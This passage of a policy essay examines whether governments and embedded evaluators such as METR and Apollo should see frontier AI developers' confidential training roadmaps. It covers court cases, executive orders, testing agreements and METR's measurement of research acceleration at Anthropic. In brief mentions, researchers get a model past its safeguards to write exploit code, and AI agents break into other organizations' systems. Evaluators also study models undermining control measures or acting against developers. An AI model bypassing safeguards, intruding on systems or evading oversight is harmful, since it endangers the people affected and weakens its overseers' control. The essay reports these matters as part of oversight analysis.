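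In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge continues. He held that xAI could sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found xAI's takings claim too abstract because the company had not shown that the information it would disclose qualified as trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional.

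xAI appealed, and in May it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. On July 22, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about these systems. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) also supports California, on behalf of 28 scholars and civil society groups. The March decision is still the latest ruling on the law.

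The ruling might not help a state that tried to publish roadmaps. xAI lost its takings argument because it had not shown which details were secret. A developer defending a roadmap could point to unannounced models, their expected sizes and their launch dates, and explain how a rival would use each.

### Plans in a state file

The takings objection is much weaker when only an official reads the plan. Monsanto kept its secret while the EPA stored the data without using or publishing it. A developer that files a confidential notice of a training run likewise keeps its secret from rivals. A clear promise of secrecy in the law would entitle the developer to compensation if the state later published the notice.

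Keeping reports confidential does less to answer a free-speech objection than a trade-secret one. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content and give them to the attorney general on request. The state would keep the reports confidential, but the court still found the requirement probably unconstitutional because it forced businesses to form and express opinions about harmful content for the government. A state therefore takes less legal risk by asking developers for dates and compute estimates than by asking them to predict how much harm their next model will do.

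Confidentiality also depends on how well the office that promises it protects the documents. California's attorney general, whose office would hold any plans it subpoenaed under SB 53, had promised to keep confidential the forms on which charities list their major donors. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the foundation found nearly 2,000 of these forms on the attorney general's public website, including dozens the day before trial.

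SB 53's public-records exemption covers incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports, but not a subpoenaed roadmap. The roadmap would have to depend on California's general exemptions, which a requester could challenge. New York may share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. Its act keeps the forwarded copies out of public records, but each transfer creates another place from which a spy could steal them. Unless Congress overrides the state laws, three states will hold overlapping reports from the same few companies.

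People also move between government and industry and take what they know with them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. If a plan leaks, compensation can't make it secret again.

A state could avoid some of this by borrowing Illinois's rules for auditors and sending an official to read the plan at the developer's office. The state would then have no copy to lose, but if the company later disputed what the plan contained, the state's only evidence would be the official's notes.

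## Voluntary access in Washington, 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had still passed no law requiring frontier developers to show the federal government their models or plans. Officials instead relied on developers to grant early access voluntarily, through agreements with the government, an executive order from President Trump, and a pledge he then signed with six companies. These arrangements gave officials access to nearly finished models but very little information about the models developers intended to train.

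### Testing agreements

The Commerce Department has a small office that tests AI models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and under Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models, and the center later renegotiated those agreements to match the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

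According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center evaluates models before and after public release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do without them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

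So the center sees working models, but the announcement does not commit companies to share their safety plans or name the next model they will train. When a model arrives for testing, officials can guess that a launch is near, which tells them about only the last few weeks of the company's roadmap.

The announcement mentions no penalty for a company that refuses. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also doubts the independence of a center that describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree* suggests that companies signed because they had watched the Pentagon turn against Anthropic and did not want the same treatment. That is a guess, and the companies may simply have wanted help from testers with classified knowledge.

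### Executive Order 14409

In April, Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The news alarmed officials, and on June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set a limit of 30 days for the government to examine a model before release. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while companies had pushed for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

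Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency, which handles code-breaking and electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to decide how capable of cyberattacks a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask officials whether a model "under development" meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer choose those partners together.

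A developer can calculate whether a planned run will cross a compute threshold before training starts, but it can't check the NSA's threshold until there is a model to test. Even then it needs the agency's help, because the tests are secret. In the earlier example, a company approved a run on March 10 and finished it on November 2. Under Commerce's abandoned 2024 rule, officials would have heard about the run in April. Under the order, they would normally see the model only after training ended, almost eight months after approval. The company could approach them earlier but would not have to.

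The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval, so developers can refuse to take part without legal penalty. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do so. Participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results. Their answers would show officials how a company built a model, but not what it will build next. The order calls for "appropriate" confidentiality, but its last section prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court against the government. A company whose secrets leaked would need another law or a written agreement as grounds to sue.

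### The June directive to Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group working on cyber defense. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

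The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same things, but it retrained the filter that blocks dangerous requests. On June 26 Commerce let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

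Commerce based the directive on its power over emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as a new use of both. The department had told companies in three published opinions that letting a foreigner use cloud software remotely is not an export, and a bill in Congress would give it the power to control such access. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about China and Russia, but it knows of no precedent for extending such a rule to every foreigner. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

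The directive gave officials no new information because it concerned a product already on sale, but the settlement gave them some. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised designated officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. Safeguards built for an unreleased model are close to a safety plan. Anthropic did not promise to announce training runs.

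Anthropic had cooperated before the launch, so the directive was not a punishment for refusing review. HSF Kramer still concludes that staying out of the voluntary framework now carries significant risk, because every developer has seen how quickly the government can stop a product. A company that receives a subpoena can keep its papers until a judge rules, but Anthropic had to shut down its best models before it could contest the directive.

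### The September accord and its deadlines

By late September, AI agents from several companies had broken into other organizations' systems, alarming the public. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, keep an internal team to check that this monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). It also has no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026).

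On December 3 the White House published dates for these commitments. By December 31 each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for the controls, and should aim to have held the board committee's first review. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

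Here, "roadmap" means a schedule that companies will publish for installing controls, such as those that stop a model from accessing computer systems it should not. It has little to do with the confidential kind of roadmap, and officials will read the same safety plan as everyone else. A company might reveal a launch date by promising a control "before our next model", but it can avoid that by using calendar dates.

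The auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's board, not to the government, according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. The accord therefore does not give officials access to companies' models, private safety plans or training intentions. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps legislation, since the signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

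### Could officials use plans to punish or favor a company?

Before Trump signed the June order, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that an administration could use security as a pretext to block or handicap a model for political reasons. He told Engadget (*Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*) that an opaque procedure would allow this. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute saw a similar danger of "weaponization" in letting officials help choose who gets a model first.

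Both were talking about finished models, but plans would give officials more ways to hurt or favor particular companies. An official who knew a developer's launch date could time a restriction for the week when it would do the most damage, and one who knew two rivals' dates could award a contract just before the favored company's new model came out. The injured company would struggle to prove any of this, because officials could classify their reasons.

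Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that the worry is realistic. The company insisted on safeguards against military use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. War Secretary Pete Hegseth then labeled it a "supply chain risk", which bars defense contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved in June. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that the Pentagon meanwhile signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. Yet the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which makes it harder to believe that the label reflected a danger in the product.

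The dispute also seems to have reached the testing center. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in April the White House asked the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started, and that some officials thought the dispute was the reason. None of this involved a confidential plan, since the Pentagon was angry about contract terms it already knew. But it is evidence that an administration will use a security power against a company it disagrees with, which is a good reason for the company to be careful about what else it hands over.

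OpenAI's case is weaker evidence. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration asked the company in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, which announced on June 26 that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. The developer called this the best route to a wide release within weeks. Such a delay costs money, and officials could favor a competitor by not asking it to do the same. But security was a plausible reason for the request, and Anthropic was under far harsher restrictions at the time, so this does not look like favoritism.

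The question of who reads the files became more pressing in the autumn. In October The Information reported that three senior officials from the center would report to the White House's science and cybersecurity chiefs. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that two former officials had confirmed an informal arrangement like this. Critics feared the White House could alter or bury findings, while others thought being closer to the president would bring the center prominence and money. The center had by then stopped publishing its research, so outsiders could not compare its test results with the administration's decisions.

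The accord's deadlines came out of a meeting with the president's task force on AI. One of the task force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Another, Andrew Ferguson, headed the FTC when it sent Media Matters the demand that a judge blocked as probable retaliation. A developer's lawyers would raise both facts before the developer handed over a roadmap, though neither proves that anyone would misuse it.

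### The case for early warning

The reply is that some dangers are too urgent to wait for a release. On December 2 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems, and it urged a faster move to newer standards. The NSA and two other agencies judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* quotes an NSA statement warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

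Replacing encryption takes years, so even a few months of warning are valuable. American and British authorities had aimed to finish the replacement by the start of 2031. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to convert their systems in the first half of 2027, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. If the government had learned of the weaknesses only when a company released a model able to find them, attackers could have learned of them the same day.

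This is good evidence for disclosing research findings early. It is a weaker argument for requiring companies to disclose training plans, because these companies came forward on their own. Voluntary disclosure leaves the government dependent on companies' willingness to come forward and on a researcher noticing that a result matters.

The agency then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine it to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. That coordination would let the agency learn which experiments come next. Of everything officials sought in 2026, this request came closest to revealing a developer's intentions, though it covered only cryptography and not whole models.

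Axios reported that Google also received the request, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more widely than the public knew and has sometimes slowed their development. A Turkish article, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, summarizes the story and adds that nobody knows which companies complied. On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic answered that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this to mean that their encryption tests were continuing. If so, a developer can still refuse the NSA, at least when two of the largest refuse together, though a smaller company that depended on government contracts might not feel able to.

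### What a statute would add

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would help developers most by limiting what officials may do with a plan. It could name the staff allowed to read the plan, require a record of each access, and bar the plan's use in contract awards or unrelated investigations. It could also let a company sue if officials broke these rules, which the June order does not.

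A law would also benefit the government. It could cover developers that refuse to volunteer, as well as training plans, which none of the 2026 arrangements cover. It would survive a change of president, unlike Biden's reporting requirement. It would also have a firmer legal basis than the June letter, which Legion's lawyers say exceeded the department's authority. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. Officials would act more slowly under a law, because they would have to give reasons and defend them.

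A statute alone does not guarantee protection. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, less time than most lawsuits need to reach a first hearing. An AI law would need its own fast review, such as a hearing before a judge within a few days of any order to stop a release, closed to the public when the evidence is classified.

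It would also need people who can understand the plans. The testing center has a staff of roughly 30, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and a yearly budget of $10 million, according to the Associated Press. If Congress gave the center a developer's compute plan without more experts, the NSA or the White House would probably read the plan instead, and the company would again have to trust the officials it was most worried about.

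## Evaluators inside the companies, and the case for showing them roadmaps

A private evaluator can read a developer's plans but has no power to ban its product or give a contract to its rival. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting people from outside organizations work in their offices and study their models. Neither company has publicly promised to show these evaluators a roadmap. But Anthropic has already shown forecasts about a future model to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models.

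### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that outside auditors check a company's safety and security claims, judge the company against its own policies and the law, and examine models that only its staff use. Four AI Assurance Levels would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors would see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word.

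At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors mostly examine one system and depend on what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they see more non-public information and assess risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. At AAL-3 auditors could compare declared compute with the logs, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Auditors would see compute and governance records, model internals and training processes, and would interview staff, with more access at higher levels.

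An auditor below AAL-3 could read a roadmap without noticing that the company had left a large training run off it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff "employee-like access". They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they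 would to colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make models do what their developers intend. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident examiners in banks, although a bank cannot remove its examiners.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is building three tiers of access. In the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

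Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to account for its decisions in public but cannot publish everything behind them. It will therefore show evaluators commercially sensitive material, such as "compute or training information", and they will publish their reasoned conclusions. The announcement does not mention roadmaps, so the METR team can probably read one only if Anthropic's own risk assessors can.

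OpenAI followed on November 16 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organizations that study how AI models behave or work internally (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behavior (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

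Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can get source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but the limits are tighter than at Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods, and that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it hears from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it another way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes these terms and argues that they fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

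Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The lack of Slack access is a serious gap for anyone trying to learn the company's plans, because staff probably discuss a changed launch date there before anyone updates a document.

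### How METR measured the speed of research at Anthropic

METR's closest look inside a developer began before these agreements and is separate from them. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

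Anthropic showed METR much of what a rival would like to see. The evaluators got benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts of a future model's metrics, past gains in the efficiency of training methods, training compute by area, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list and its acknowledgment that Anthropic held back a few items as too sensitive. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

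The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR placed each model's score on a timeline and compared the growth rate before and after October 2025. Models that never went on sale have no release date, so METR used the day most Anthropic employees got access to them. Three of these models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

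METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in the scores. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fit the data about equally well. With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7, and METR's 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

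After weighing the scores with the interviews and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

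So "around twice" is a judgment by people who saw a lot, and the benchmark data alone would also fit a much smaller change. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later jump. The index also favors tasks with checkable answers.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason: it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on the missing evidence, but it conceded that readers would have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,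 accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he thinks publishing what drives the speed-up risks "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Redactions were much less of a problem for readers of an earlier METR project, on the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about how fast a company is moving is evidently much harder to publish, and a roadmap is evidence of that kind.

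METR also compared the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private text that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

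### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

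Outsiders can't check a statement like that by testing Anthropic's current models. Few people had reason to doubt this one, because the company was admitting to more risk. But a developer that announced it didn't expect to cross such a threshold for another year would be relying on the same kind of private expectation and excusing itself from extra precautions.

### From a commitment to the plans behind it

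The case for showing evaluators a roadmap begins with commitments about future models. The EU's code of practice asks companies to estimate when they will have a model in the next risk tier. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its finding of very low sabotage risk from two Claude models also held for future models within a stated scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the industry to slow down and called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to do so. Such a promise is about what a company will train next, so the evaluators would be checking its plans.

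An auditor can check most safety commitments without a forecast. The model and the company's records are enough to check whether the company tested the model before release, protected its weights or reported an incident. Checking those commitments would not justify asking to see the roadmap.

The next step in the argument is that nobody can check a forecast properly without the plans behind it. Suppose a developer promises better protection against theft before its models score 20 points higher than today's on a capability index, and its models have gained 10 points a year. The developer has 24 months at that rate, but less than 13 if progress is running 1.9 times as fast. METR's lowest and highest multiples, 1.1 and 2.9, give it about 22 months and a little over eight.

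An auditor who knows only the trend cannot narrow that range. If the roadmap shows one large run ending in seven months and another in 14, each with an expected gain of about 15 points, the second model would be the one to cross the threshold, unless the first beat its forecast by five points. The auditor can then ask how often earlier models have beaten their forecasts by that much and whether the new protection will be ready in seven months.

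Scoring a developer's old forecasts against results is a useful check, but an auditor has reason to see the plans too. A developer makes only a few large models a year, so a record of its forecasts takes a long time to build up. METR's experience also suggests that past results aren't enough. It could estimate the present speed of research from past data, but it struggled to judge the next 12 months, and its view changed as it learned more about compute, data and methods.

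Financial auditors already work this way. Under US standards, they consider whether a client can stay in business over the following year. If they seriously doubt it, they must examine management's recovery plans and any forecasts those plans depend on, but they do not get to read every plan the client has.

The argument supports access only to the plans on which a particular commitment depends.

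| Commitment | What the auditor needs to read | What the auditor can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before every training run above a set size | Dates and sizes of planned runs, and the test schedule | Forecasts of ability, release dates |
| An estimate of when a model will reach the next risk tier | Planned runs up to that date, expected scores, and the dates for the required safeguards | Prices, product features, training methods |
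| Extra precautions once the company expects AI to speed up its research sharply | Its estimates of the speed-up, planned use of AI agents in research, and the split of compute between experiments and training | Customer contracts, release dates |
| Safe behavior of a model already on sale | No plans | The whole roadmap |

An auditor who sees only an extract also has to know that the extract is complete. Final training runs take a small share of research compute (about a tenth at OpenAI in 2024, by Denain and Wu's estimate), so a company could hide an unlisted run inside its budget for experiments. The auditor therefore needs the compute plan's totals for each broad kind of work as well, to compare later with the logs. Even with these totals, the auditor would see far less than the full roadmap.

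An auditor with this access could catch a problem that neither model tests nor a published forecast would reveal. For example, a company might expect to reach a dangerous tier in the summer of 2027 and plan to finish the required security work in June. That forecast may be reasonable, but if the compute plan shows a large training run ending in February, the resulting model could reach the tier before the security work is done. The auditor could report that a safeguard is due after the earliest date the company might need it, without publishing either date.

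### Evaluators who depend on the company

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and the two organizations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules that govern accountants.

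Money is a smaller worry for METR. It takes donations instead of fees, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR's *Updates* put its latest fundraising at about $71 million in six months. But the companies choose their evaluators, and a group that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

METR's conduct so far is some evidence against the charge. It said publicly that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, and it reported that the company had removed most of the best evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it expected the company to revise the public text to match the changes METR had examined. But Anthropic was willing to tolerate all of this, and nobody knows what would happen if METR reported that a profitable launch should wait.

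An evaluator's dependence on the company is as much a reason to distrust its conclusions about a finished model as its conclusions about a roadmap. Roadmap access makes the problem somewhat worse, because the evaluator holds more secrets and needs the company's consent to reveal more of its findings. The remedies mostly concern how the evaluator is appointed. A company could commit to a fixed term of access that it cannot cut short, or let an independent body pick the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose that a nonprofit accredit and discipline auditors under government-approved standards.

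### Whether staff would stop writing candid plans

Executives who know that outsiders will read a plan may write a vaguer one, or settle the important points in conversation. The same objection has long been raised in accounting. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the tax authority demanded papers in which an accounting firm had assessed how much extra tax its client might owe. A lower court had protected the papers so that companies would stay frank with their auditors. The Supreme Court refused to protect them, partly because companies need a clean opinion on their accounts, and an auditor who suspects that a client is hiding something can decline to give one.

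An AI evaluator has much less leverage, because a developer can sell its models without anyone's approval. The case also shows developers that a government agency can demand an auditor's papers as well as the company's own, so it can demand a candid plan from whoever has a copy. Developers have recent reason to worry about this. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general accused the company of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

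How much candor a company would lose depends on the document. A compute plan has to be accurate because engineers use it to allocate chips, and a company that made it vague for auditors would mostly confuse its own staff. Forecasts of model performance are similar because the company uses them to set budgets. Strategy papers are the most likely to become less frank, since staff could discuss a competitor or a regulator by phone instead. None of the commitments in the table depends on a strategy paper, so auditors don't need to read those papers.

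Anthropic's two August reports suggest that companies will be franker with an evaluator than with the public. In the version METR read, Anthropic gave the higher estimate and admitted that the real figure might exceed it. This is only one case, and Anthropic knew it would control what METR could quote.

Interviews are more easily compromised than documents. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may question, and its attestation rule gives it a say over what Apollo publishes from the interviews. An engineer who thinks a launch date is reckless would have to say so to an outsider the company has approved, and might expect the company to learn of the remark when Apollo asks it to attest.

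### Leaks to rivals

McCandlish's defense of the redactions is the best argument against sharing. McCandlish argues that if details of what makes research faster reach other laboratories, they will speed up too, and the danger METR was measuring will grow. That is a good reason to keep methods from the public, but a weaker reason to keep an evaluator from reading dates, sizes and expected scores, which reveal no methods.

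Even so, dates and sizes are valuable, and attackers target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the second, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A group that held several developers' roadmaps would attract more capable attackers.

METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the same people read both companies' roadmaps, a careless remark could reveal to one company when the other plans to launch. This would cause commercial harm, and the companies could also use the information to coordinate their releases, which competition law forbids. METR would need a separate team for each company, and neither team should see the other's notes.

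Evaluators who read roadmaps could also trade shares on what they learn, a risk that few people have discussed. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November, and a delayed model could move the share price of a listed developer or its suppliers. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess. Anyone who reads a roadmap should also avoid shares in the developer's competitors and chip suppliers.

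### Plans that change

Because roadmaps change, a forecast that an auditor approves in March may be wrong by June. As a partial answer, Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding state its assumptions and lapse once they no longer hold. The auditor of the imaginary company above would write that the finding holds only while the two runs keep their planned sizes and order. The company would have to report a change, and the finding would then expire.

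Under these rules the auditor certifies only that the forecast followed from the plans on a given day, not that it will come true. Changes to a plan can also be informative. If a company moves a launch two months earlier but keeps the same date for its safety tests, a reader would need both versions of the plan to notice.

But an evaluator has to stay long enough to see both versions. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are long enough to study a model but probably too short to see a roadmap change more than once or twice. Amodei described the access Anthropic was committing to as ongoing, so METR's team there is better placed to follow a plan over a year.

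### Terms for reading a plan

The least burdensome safeguard is for evaluators to read plans on site. METR's team uses Anthropic's hardware, and OpenAI has set up a secure on-site environment for its assessors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an auditing team should see the most sensitive items, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An evaluator that keeps no copies also has little to hand over if an agency subpoenas it.

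The company could also give the evaluator a digital fingerprint of each document, a short code computed from the file that reveals nothing about its contents. If the two later disagreed about what a plan contained, the company would have to produce the file, and anyone could recompute the code to check whether the file had been altered.

Summaries can replace many originals. Staff could prepare a two-page extract that gives the size of each planned run as a range and its end date by quarter. The evaluator would then check a few entries against the underlying records. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive to share directly. That works only if the evaluator can test the summarizer, since the company would probably run it on its own model.

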